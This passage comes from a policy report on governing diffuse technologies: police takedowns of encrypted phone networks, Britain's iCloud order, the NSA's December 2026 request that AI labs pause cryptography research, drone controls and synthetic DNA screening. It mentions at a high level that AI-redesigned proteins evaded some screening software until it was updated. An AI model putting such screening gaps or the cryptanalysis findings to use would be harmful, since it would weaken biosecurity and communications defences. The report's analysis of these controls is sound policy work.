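|---|---|---|---|
| EncroChat, 2020 | French and Dutch police sent malware to the phones | About 60,000 users; intercepted phones in 122 countries | 6,558 arrests worldwide by June 2023 |
| Sky ECC, 2021 | Belgian, Dutch and French police intercepted and decrypted messages | About 170,000 users, of whom police monitored some 70,000 | Dozens of arrests in Belgium and the Netherlands on the first day, and many later cases |
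| Anom, 2019–2021 | The FBI secretly ran the network and received a copy of every message | About 12,000 devices in more than 100 countries | More than 800 arrests by June 2021, in an operation involving 16 countries |

Europol, the EU's police agency, reported that many EncroChat users switched to Sky ECC phones. When police closed Sky ECC too, Anom's active users rose from about 3,000 to about 9,000, by the US Justice Department's count. Switching usually weakens a control, but here it moved users from one network that the police were reading to another.

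Police closed two smaller networks in 2024: Ghost, which had several thousand users, and Matrix, which had about 8,000. Europol said that earlier operations had fragmented the market and that criminals were turning to less established or custom-built tools. Others may have moved to free apps such as Signal, whose operator cannot read messages and whose users include millions of honest people. Arrest totals do not measure how many did so, because they include only people the police caught.

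These networks also had unusual customers. French investigators estimated that over 90 percent of EncroChat's customers in France were criminals, which made it easier to justify reading everyone's messages. A government with the same access to a mainstream service would be reading mostly innocent people's messages.

### Britain's order to Apple

The British government has sought access to a service of that kind. In January 2025 it served Apple with a *technical capability notice*, a secret order requiring a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. The notice concerned iCloud, where Apple customers store backups, photos and files. By default, Apple holds the keys and can hand over data when it receives a warrant. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep the keys for most of their data on their own devices, so Apple cannot read that data. According to court documents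 described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice covered users worldwide and required Apple to remove the protection where "reasonably practicable".

In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain, so it held the keys to their data, as it did for other customers. One writer quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* argues that this satisfied the law without Apple building a "backdoor". Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, also judges that Apple in effect complied.

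Existing users were harder to deal with because Apple never had their keys and cannot recover them. Apple says it cannot turn the feature off for these users and will require them to do it themselves if they want to keep their accounts. The anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) found that Apple had still set no public deadline by late November 2026, 21 months after the withdrawal.

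Britain narrowed the order under pressure from the United States. President Trump compared it to something one hears about China, and the director of national intelligence warned that it could expose Americans' data. According to Privacy International's timeline in *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Britain had withdrawn the first notice and issued a second aimed at British users. A tribunal dismissed Apple's original claim that month because circumstances had changed. Apple went back to the tribunal in the summer of 2026 (Constantin 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*).

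The government had tried to keep even the existence of the litigation secret, arguing that publishing the bare details of the case would damage national security, as the judges Singh and Johnson recorded in 2025. The tribunal rejected that argument, and on 19 November 2026 it confirmed that Apple had received a notice. It has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and Martin reports that the main hearing is due in the first half of 2027. The government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain help it has given police for years.

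British users can still avoid the order by making encrypted backups on their own computers or storing files they have encrypted themselves, but it affects those who keep Apple's default settings. In 2018 two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that criminals would not just change services if they learned that police had access. The EncroChat customers who bought Sky ECC phones are evidence against that, although the move didn't protect them. But most iCloud users are not professional criminals and may well stay with iCloud.

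### Europe's dispute over scanning

In 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to look for images of child sexual abuse and attempts to groom children. Some of these services use end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. To comply, such a service would have to check messages on the user's phone before encrypting them, a method called *client-side scanning*.

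Supporters point out that companies send child-protection authorities tens of millions of reports a year, mostly from services whose content they can read, and that encryption could end many of those reports. Opponents object that the software would inspect everyone's messages without grounds for suspicion and that a later government could add other material to the search. They also worry about false alarms. For illustration, a filter that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 images would flag 100,000 innocent images a day on a service that carried a billion daily, and large services do operate at that scale.

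The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. National governments took until November 2025 to agree a common position, which dropped compulsory scanning but would let companies continue scanning voluntarily. They then had to negotiate a final law with the Parliament. The EU had not compelled any encrypted service to scan by then, so there was no user response to measure. Signal had said it would leave the European market rather than comply. Its code is public, so a determined user could install a version without the scanner, though app stores could refuse to carry it.

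### The case against special access

Security researchers have objected to such schemes since Clipper. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), fifteen of them, including Blaze, argued that no one knows how to give police access to encrypted data at scale without making it less secure for everyone. Good modern systems delete the key to a conversation soon afterwards, so a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages. A system built for police access has to keep those keys, or another way of recovering the messages. Whoever stores them becomes an attractive target, and the extra software may contain mistakes, as Clipper's did. A company that gives one government access will also find it harder to refuse others.

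Intruders have already exploited access that companies built for the police. In 2004 and 2005 unknown attackers used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had entered several US telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging.

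This objection is strong against the British order and compulsory scanning, both of which would change a product that ordinary people rely on. It is weaker against the EncroChat operation, because the police attacked one company's phones and left everyone else's encryption unchanged. They did expose EncroChat's law-abiding customers, but that raises a different objection, to surveillance without individual suspicion, which courts in several countries have had to consider.

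### Is diffuse technology ungovernable?

Encryption supports that conclusion only if governing a technology means halting it. No government recalled PGP, and no police operation since has removed an encryption algorithm from circulation. But governments have repeatedly been able to act against the companies that packaged those algorithms into products. Police could find EncroChat's servers and use its system for installing software on customers' phones. Britain had leverage over Apple because Apple did not want to lose its business there. Even in the 1990s, when the code was already public, export rules determined which encryption most people's browsers contained.

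An open-weight model is like PGP in this respect, and an agent on a company's servers is closer to EncroChat. But leaving a hosted service is harder with AI than with encryption, because Signal runs on a cheap phone while a large model may need several expensive processors. More people will therefore stay with a host even after it imposes conditions they dislike. This makes the history of encryption a poor guide to how many AI users would switch, though it suggests that the most determined would.

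### The dispute of December 2026

AI has given the US government a reason to control cryptography again, this time by restricting the search for weaknesses. AI companies were still publishing this research openly in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use.

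Later findings did concern encryption in use, and the companies did not publish them. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to *post-quantum* encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The next day the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

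Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official US post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement announced no pause and cited with approval an argument against slowing legitimate research.

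Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, said that Google had also paused. The NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and first access to significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less certain that every company had complied with the request. He also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research.

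The argument the companies cited came from Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Goldwasser supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to repair their systems, but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories". People trust an encryption method because many researchers have tried to break it, so a pause also deprives defenders of information. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in the field, but the security expert Christopher Soghoian makes a similar point. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain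 a monopoly over math."

The best argument for a pause is that the companies would not produce new work that could be stolen. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work, and a thief would not need to repeat the research. A pause at three companies could also cover most of the leading research for a while. The government could never have achieved similar coverage with PGP after its release.

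It is uncertain how long that advantage would last. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic had reportedly paused since October, so if the same gap applied to cryptography, a Chinese company could find the same weaknesses by about January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027, and to finish critical systems sooner. Most organisations have fewer specialists and will probably take longer.

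## Consumer drones: makers, airspace rules and parts

No government can halt drone flights, because owners already have the aircraft and anyone can build another from parts that many other products use. Drones should still be easier to govern than encryption programs, because they are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and sell. For more than a decade, software from one Chinese company kept most of its customers from flying near airports.

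### Why drones spread

A small drone with four propellers is unstable, so a computer called a flight controller has to balance it. Sensors measure how the drone is tilting, and the controller corrects the speed of each motor hundreds of times a second. The smartphone industry made most of the parts cheap, including motion sensors, satellite positioning receivers, cameras and lithium batteries. Volunteers and university researchers wrote ArduPilot and PX4, two free flight programs that can hold a drone in position or fly it along a route. Anyone may copy or change them.

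In 2013, the Shenzhen company DJI put these parts into the Phantom, a drone that sold for under $700 and that beginners could fly almost straight out of the box. DJI now has over half of the American commercial drone market, according to Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026). Regulators can therefore reach most ready-made drones through one company, but not drones that people build themselves.

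### Registration and Remote ID

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, has required most drone owners to register since December 2015. The register held roughly 800,000 drones in late 2024. Recreational flyers pay $5 and mark their registration number on every drone they own that weighs 250 grams or more, but a police officer cannot read that number when the drone is a hundred metres up.

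Remote ID is meant to solve that problem by having the drone broadcast its identity, position and speed over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, along with the location of the pilot or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal, but only the authorities can match it to a registered owner. DroneLife (2024) reports that the FAA was due to enforce the rule fully from September 2023 but gave manufacturers and pilots until 16 March 2024 to comply.

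Three months later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Drones* (2024) that police were hardly using Remote ID. The state, local and tribal forces that auditors contacted knew little about it, and the FAA had no date for giving police direct access to owners' details. The audit examined how police could use the signal and whether it suited advanced operations such as traffic management. It did not examine how many drones transmit the signal, so it gives no estimate of compliance.

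Progress since then has been slow. According to GAO, the FAA had built a system for sharing registration data by January 2026, but the Justice Department chose not to take part. In March 2026, FAA staff showed police at a conference how to look up drones with an app. The Department of Homeland Security had expected to finish its own app by August 2025, but GAO still lists that recommendation as open.

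The FAA has rarely penalized drone operators. Between October 2022 and June 2024 it proposed fines against 27 of them, while receiving more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, or over 2,000 in all. Such reports had risen from 238 in 2014 to more than 650 in just over seven months of 2015. They are a poor measure of danger, because some of the objects turn out to be birds or balloons and the number of drones has grown. The FAA also often prefers to educate careless pilots rather than fine them. Still, GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* reports that FAA inspectors said they had trouble getting key information for investigations, and GAO's *Drones take flight so do concerns about safety* calls finding the operator one of the biggest challenges for police.

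Remote ID can help police even if only law-abiding pilots comply. A smuggler can switch off the transmitter or build a drone without one, but police have fewer unknown drones to investigate when lawful pilots identify themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 drones fly over a city during a big event and two of them are hostile and not transmitting. If 60 percent of the lawful pilots transmit, police have about 41 unidentified drones to check, compared with about seven if 95 percent do.

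Authorities need a way to separate suspicious drones from harmless sightings. In late 2024 the FBI received more than 5,000 tips about mysterious drones over New Jersey and nearby states. Only about 100 were worth pursuing, and federal agencies concluded that people had mostly seen lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars.

Remote ID does this job imperfectly. Recreational pilots may lawfully switch it off on drones under 250 grams, so a missing signal does not prove bad intent. The broadcast is also not authenticated, so a hostile pilot can imitate a lawful one. Identifiers for AI agents would have the same weakness unless they were hard to forge.

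### The fence in DJI's software

Remote ID helps police after a drone has taken off, while DJI's *geofence* could stop the flight. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its satellite position with a map of restricted areas, warned the pilot and would not fly into those areas. DJI introduced the system voluntarily in 2013 and extended it to central Washington after one of its drones crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015. A pilot with a good reason to fly in a restricted area could ask DJI to unlock the drone.

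Determined users could get around the geofence. Some bought modified software that removed it, and people who built their own drones never had it. It was most useful against customers who did not know the airspace rules or did not bother to check them.

On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced its American no-fly zones with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It had begun doing so in Europe a year earlier. DJI (2025) argued that regulators now had their own maps and that final responsibility lay with the pilot. It also pointed out that geofencing had delayed legitimate work, because a pilot could get instant permission from the FAA and still have to wait for a DJI employee to unlock the drone. This was especially awkward for emergency services. DJI added that regulators had never required geofencing in over a decade, and that the change in Europe had brought "no evidence of increased risk", though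 it gave no figures.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, disagreed. Schulman saw strong evidence that the fence had improved safety and expected many more drones to enter airspace near airports, especially ones flown by less informed users. In the first three months of 2025 the FAA counted 411 reports of drones near airports, about a quarter more than a year earlier. That fits the prediction, but the New Jersey scare had also made people more alert to drones, and three months is too short to separate the two effects.

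On 9 January, four days before the update that removed the geofence, a small DJI drone damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles fires. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted* (2025) used this collision, the best-known accident from that month, to illustrate the danger of removing the geofence, but it happened too early to be evidence of the removal's effects. The drone may not have been transmitting Remote ID, but the FBI still found the pilot, who had agreed to plead guilty by the end of the month.

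The law can make a dominant maker an effective control point whether or not the maker chooses to be one. American law, for example, requires makers to build Remote ID into most new drones. The United States could have made a geofence a condition of sale as well. DJI wanted to sell there and had already written the software, so complying would have cost it little. But the government left the decision to DJI, which added the geofence and later removed it as it saw fit.

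Even a maker willing to restrict its drones has less control over those it has already sold. To receive the January 2025 change, pilots had to connect the flight app to the internet and press "Update". If DJI restored the geofence, the people most eager to avoid it could presumably leave their drones offline.

### Keeping foreign drones out

The United States has since moved to reduce its dependence on DJI. Almost every device with a radio needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone may import or sell it. In December 2025 national security agencies determined that foreign-made drones posed unacceptable risks, citing possible attacks, spying and damage to American manufacturers. The FCC (2025) then put all such drones on its Covered List of equipment that cannot receive new approvals. Shops could still sell models the FCC had approved earlier, and owners could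 keep flying the drones they had.

The ban also covers parts. Drones are the only type of device whose entry on the list explicitly includes components, according to Steptoe's *FCC adds drones to the covered list*. The restricted parts include flight controllers, cameras, batteries and motors, as the law firm Wiley explains in *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action* (2025).

Officials have since made many exceptions. By July 2026, the FCC (2026) had exempted toy drones and, until January 2028, drones on a Pentagon-approved list or with enough American content. Fifteen companies had conditional approval for particular products and can keep that approval if they carry out plans to move production to the United States.

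The ban also led to a dispute about rebranding. A July 2026 FCC notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026), names eight little-known companies that, according to press reports, were selling copies of restricted equipment. None answered the FCC's inquiries. A ninth company, the farm-drone maker XAG, asked for more time because Chinese export law might bar it from answering two of the questions. The FCC proposed to stop imports and sales of all nine companies' approved products. The lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht, in sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026), explains that the proposal would leave the original approvals in place, so people who had already bought the drones could still fly them legally.

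Four days later the FCC (2026) proposed to end sales of approved foreign drones that it considers "military-grade". Its definition includes drones that weigh at least 55 pounds, can spray pesticide, or carry a thermal camera or a distance-measuring laser sensor. Popa (2026) reports in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* that three popular camera drones would have to leave the market, including DJI's Air 3S and Mini 5 Pro. Both use a laser sensor to avoid obstacles, so the proposal would treat a safety feature as a sign of military use.

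Both measures were still proposals in August 2026. Importers can bring in more stock while a measure is only proposed. The FCC had recognised this problem in June, when it banned sales of older telecommunications equipment at ten days' notice. The same law firm's *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* records that DJI has challenged its place on the list at the FCC and in a federal appeals court. DJI is also fighting a Pentagon designation as a Chinese military company. That designation restricts defence contracts but not sales to the public, and a court ordered a new review of it in August (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*).

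These rules stop sales but not flights, so the number of DJI drones in American hands will fall only as they break or wear out. Meanwhile, the government is weakening its influence over DJI, which writes the drones' software, because a company that can no longer launch products in a country has less reason to add safety features for that country's regulators.

### Parts in the war in Ukraine

In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, DJI suspended sales in both countries. Both armies kept getting DJI drones through traders and volunteers in other countries. DJI has "firmly condemned" the use of its products in combat, Xinhua reports, but it cannot control resale.

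China began requiring export licences for some drones and parts, including certain engines and thermal cameras, in September 2023. The rules delayed Ukrainian manufacturers, which relied heavily on Chinese parts, and gave Ukraine another reason to develop its own suppliers. Ukraine still made about two million drones in 2024, most of them small attack drones costing a few hundred dollars each. In March 2025 a Ukrainian company, Vyriy, delivered a batch of 1,000 drones assembled from Ukrainian-made components.

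Western governments tried to keep electronics from Russia and Iran. When Ukrainian investigators took apart an Iranian Shahed attack drone in 2022, they traced 40 of the 52 components they examined to American companies. Many were chips also used in consumer goods, and distributors resell such chips so often that the maker may not know where they end up. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of goods important on the battlefield were only about 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions.

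The controls did make those goods more expensive. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices Russia paid China for restricted goods rose by 87 percent on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods sold to other countries. A country at war will pay that much, though a hobbyist or a petty criminal might not. Controls on advanced AI chips at least start from a better position, because very few companies can make the chips.

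### Defending a single site

An airport or prison that cannot rely on any of these controls has to watch for drones itself. Radar and cameras can spot one, and radio sensors can pick up the link to its pilot. Defenders can then jam that link, take over the drone or shoot it down. All three can endanger other people, because jamming may disrupt legitimate signals and a falling drone may hit someone. American law reserved such powers for a few federal departments until December 2025, when Congress extended them to trained state and local police.

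Detection can fail even at a major airport. In December 2018, reported drone sightings closed Gatwick, near London, for much of three days and disrupted about 1,000 flights, and police never charged anyone. Newer drones can be harder to stop. Russia and Ukraine both fly some that are controlled through a long optical fibre unreeled behind them, so there is no radio link to detect or jam.

DJI's geofence protected hundreds of sensitive sites against careless pilots at DJI's expense. Now that DJI has ended it, local defence is more important. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* warned that these sites might have to buy their own defences.

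### Accidents as the measure

Regulators can reply that their rules should be judged by how well they prevent accidents, which is their everyday task, rather than by whether they stop attackers. Most people who fly dangerously do so through ignorance or carelessness. In September 2017 a DJI drone hit an army helicopter near New York. The pilot was flying it from about two and a half miles away, could not see it and did not know that temporary flight restrictions were in force. Investigators found the pilot by tracing a serial number on a piece of motor lodged in the helicopter. Registration, training and Remote ID are aimed at people like this. By the end of 2025, no collision with a consumer drone had brought down an airliner.

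The reply defends Remote ID well, but it also strengthens the case for the geofence, which regulators never required. If careless pilots cause most of the danger, a geofence that works on them is worth keeping even though a saboteur can remove it.

### How authorities can ground crewed aircraft

The FAA halted crewed civilian aviation over the United States on 11 September 2001. At about 9:45 a.m., after hijackers had flown airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, it ordered all civilian aircraft in the country's airspace to land. About 4,500 did so, and the sky was clear of civilian traffic by 12:15 p.m. The order worked because controllers could see most of the aircraft on radar and speak to their pilots, and because almost all of them wanted to comply.

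| | Crewed aircraft | Consumer drone |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Licensed after training and tests | Often a hobbyist who has passed a short online test, or none |
| Machine | Certified design, regular inspections | Ready-made or built at home |
| Take-off | Usually an airport or airfield | Almost anywhere |
| Contact during flight | Radar and radio | Short-range broadcast, if switched on |
| An order to land | Controllers can radio the pilot | No channel that reaches every pilot |

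Even this system could not control the hijackers. On three of the four planes, they had switched off the transponders, which identify an aircraft to controllers. United Airlines Flight 93 was still in the air when the order went out, and it crashed after its passengers fought back. But as the other aircraft landed, air defenders had fewer planes to check, and any that stayed up became easier to notice. An order to ground all drones would help police much less in this way, because they could not see most of the drones or tell whether the pilots had heard the order.

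## Gene-editing kits and synthetic DNA

CRISPR is a method of cutting DNA at a chosen point. Researchers showed in 2012 how to adapt it from a bacterial defence against viruses. A short strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, guides a protein, usually Cas9, to the matching place, where the protein makes the cut. The cell then repairs the break, often with errors that disable the gene. If the experimenter also supplies a new piece of DNA, the cell may build it into the gap. Older editing tools needed a specially engineered protein for every target, but CRISPR needs only a new guide, which is cheap enough for schools and hobbyists.

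The Odin, a company run by former NASA researcher Josiah Zayner, sells the best-known home gene-editing kit, which costs less than $200. It contains a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* bacteria, CRISPR components, nutrient plates and simple tools. A beginner who follows the instructions can change one gene so that the bacteria survive an antibiotic that would normally kill them.

This is a long way from making a dangerous pathogen. To cause an epidemic, a microbe has to infect people, withstand their immune systems and spread to others. One edit to a weakened laboratory strain gives it none of those abilities. The kit is more likely to harm an owner who tries gene editing on their own body.

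### Rules for kits and their users

In October 2017 Zayner injected his arm at a conference with CRISPR components meant to make the muscle grow. The injection had no visible effect. The next month the US Food and Drug Administration warned that it was illegal to sell gene therapies for people to give themselves, or kits for making such therapies. The Odin could still sell its bacterial kits, which it did not market as treatments. Zayner later expressed regret about the injection and worried that imitators would get hurt.

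California passed the first American law on gene-editing kits in 2019. Since January 2020, sellers there have had to state, on the website before purchase and on the package, that gene therapy kits are not for self-administration. The law does not limit who may buy one. A label may help customers who misunderstand the product, but it would not have stopped Zayner, who already understood it.

European rules apply to the work itself. Under the EU's directive on contained use, anyone who genetically modifies microbes must first assess the risks and must notify the authorities before first using any premises for this work, and a home kitchen will rarely qualify. Germany's consumer protection office warned in 2017 that people who used the kits outside a licensed laboratory risked fines of up to €50,000. That year, Bavarian inspectors tested some of The Odin's kits and found bacteria that can cause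 disease, apparently from contamination. The EU's disease control agency judged the risk to healthy users low, but German authorities banned imports of the kits. Inspectors could find these bacteria by testing the kits, but they have no practical way to find out who is editing bacteria at home.

In 2004 the FBI investigated Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo who kept harmless bacteria for exhibitions, as a possible bioterrorist. Prosecutors instead charged him with fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008. From about 2009 the FBI took a friendlier approach to community laboratories, where amateurs share equipment. Agents visited them, and in 2012 the bureau invited amateur biologists from several countries to a meeting in California. The bureau wanted amateurs to know whom to call if a newcomer worried them. Such reporting can work only where other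 people are around to notice, but in a 2013 survey by the Wilson Center, an American research institute, only about 8 percent of amateur biologists said they worked exclusively at home.

No study appears to have measured whether any of these rules reduced injuries or unsafe experiments. Nobody is known to have caused an outbreak with a home kit, before or after the rules existed, so the lack of outbreaks is poor evidence that the rules work.

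### The companies that make DNA to order

The seller of a kit chooses the DNA inside it. A biologist who wants a different sequence usually orders it from a company that makes and ships the DNA. Short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length ones in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a report by EBRC, an American group of engineering biologists.

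This service also made it possible to obtain a virus without a sample of it. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook, New York, announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from purchased DNA and a published genome (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, 2026). The DNA cost $300,000 at the time. The equivalent would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

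Experts disagree about how much danger follows from cheaper DNA. Some argue that ordering DNA is only the first step in a complicated process, and that novices still lack the tacit knowledge to complete it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, told the US Senate in 2024 that thousands of people already have the skill to make infectious viruses from commercial DNA. Both can be right, because even a tiny share of the public can amount to thousands of people, which is a lot to trust with the ability to make a virus that could cause a pandemic.

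DNA suppliers are a better control point than most sellers of laboratory goods because an order shows both who is buying and what they want. An order for pipettes reveals almost nothing about its purpose. IFP and its research partners compared more than 200 other places to intervene, including pipettes and safety cabinets, and found none as promising.

A company that screens its orders uses software to compare the DNA in each one, and the proteins it would encode, with databases that include dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, an expert decides whether to accept the order, question the customer or refuse. The company also verifies the customer's identity and checks the name against lists of banned buyers. For sensitive orders, it asks what the research is for and whether the customer belongs to a genuine laboratory. Governments have considered similar know-your-customer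 rules for companies that rent out computing power.

Screening software is now cheap or free, so most of the cost of screening is paying staff to investigate customers. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, compared with $1.18 when AI gathered the information, with no loss of accuracy. The price of DNA has fallen much faster than the cost of expert time, so a company that screens carefully gives up a growing share of its margin.

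### A voluntary standard

DNA synthesis companies began screening orders before any government asked them to. In 2009 two large manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper standard that would drop human review and have software check orders against a preselected, continually updated list of worrying sequences. Critics said it was weaker than what many companies already did, and the two withdrew it within months. That November they joined three competitors in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose standard requires expert review of suspicious matches. Members also keep screening records for eight years and sell DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine research institutions.

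The consortium's members make about 80 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, by a common estimate. But someone planning harm may seek out a supplier outside the consortium, so the number of those companies matters as well as how much they sell. IFP counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA, about a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that by 2024 the major companies commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

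The companies that don't screen have little reason to start. No one is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, and if somebody did, investigators might be unable to trace the material to its maker. The company would pay for screening, but the benefit would go to everyone else. Under Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers, a missing private incentive like this is a reason to impose legal duties. The large manufacturers have asked for such duties, partly because they are tired of competing with companies that skip the expense.

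### How well screening has done in tests

In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it delivered to a London house. The story embarrassed the industry and encouraged more companies to screen orders.

Esvelt's team ran a much larger test after the consortium had been operating for over a decade. With the FBI's approval, the team ordered DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people, from 38 companies. The buyer used a false name and had no connection with influenza research. Esvelt (2024) told the Senate that 36 of the companies shipped the order.

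Each company saw only its own order, so the test does not show that all 36 ignored their own rules. The study's methods caused a heated dispute. But IFP says several unpublished tests, conducted with industry and government, also found screening too weak to stop a determined buyer. IFP staff had a short fragment of Ebola virus DNA delivered to a shared office and were asked no questions.

AI also created a problem for companies that do screen orders. Software that looks for similarity to known dangerous proteins may miss one that AI has redesigned to have a different sequence but perhaps the same function. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz describe how researchers worked with the industry to find and repair this weakness before publishing it. In the resulting study, published in *Science* in 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues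 used AI to generate tens of thousands of variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs. The results varied widely, and one program missed more than three-quarters of the variants. After updates, the programs caught an average of about 97 percent of the variants judged most likely to still work.

The team did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful. The remaining 3 percent therefore measures gaps in the software, and far fewer variants may be working toxins. A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), tested the four updated programs on shorter fragments of redesigned proteins. Two detected them reliably down to 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, and the other two improved after upgrades.

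Software makers could fix this weakness within months because only a few programs were involved. Getting another hundred companies to use any screening program is harder but would probably do more good at present, because a buyer does not need AI to disguise an order if the supplier does not screen.

### The American rules

The US government published voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders in 2010, the first from any national government, and broadened it in 2023. Under a 2024 White House framework, scientists with federal life-science grants were to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that declared that they screened orders, starting in April 2025. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework in January 2025, and in May he gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

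The new US policy on DNA screening took 18 months to produce. It was issued on 5 November 2026 and will take full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers that check customers and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more. The 2024 framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening services, which must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

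The policy does not bind companies, laboratories or individuals who use only private money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded customers may well screen everyone, since running two systems is awkward, but those that serve only privately funded customers do not have to change their practices. NIST's new duties also depend on funding that Congress has yet to guarantee.

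American screening requirements can also affect suppliers abroad. Shortly before the new policy appeared, Mehta and Hopkins argued that foreign suppliers would have to meet such requirements to keep their American customers, who account for about 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases. IFP found at least one German company that had adopted better screening software so that its customers could qualify for American grants. This pressure works on exporters but would not affect a small company that sells only in its own region.

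### Laws in progress

Several governments are considering requiring every seller of synthetic DNA to screen orders, regardless of who funds the research. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling on Congress to pass such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

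| Place | Measure | Whom it binds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Full effect due in October 2027 |
| United States | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, and a House bill | Gene synthesis providers, whoever their customers are | Neither passed |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
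| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Government has named compulsory screening a priority |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private as well as public suppliers | Stalled over other provisions |
| China | No national screening rule | Nobody | Some large companies follow the consortium's standard |

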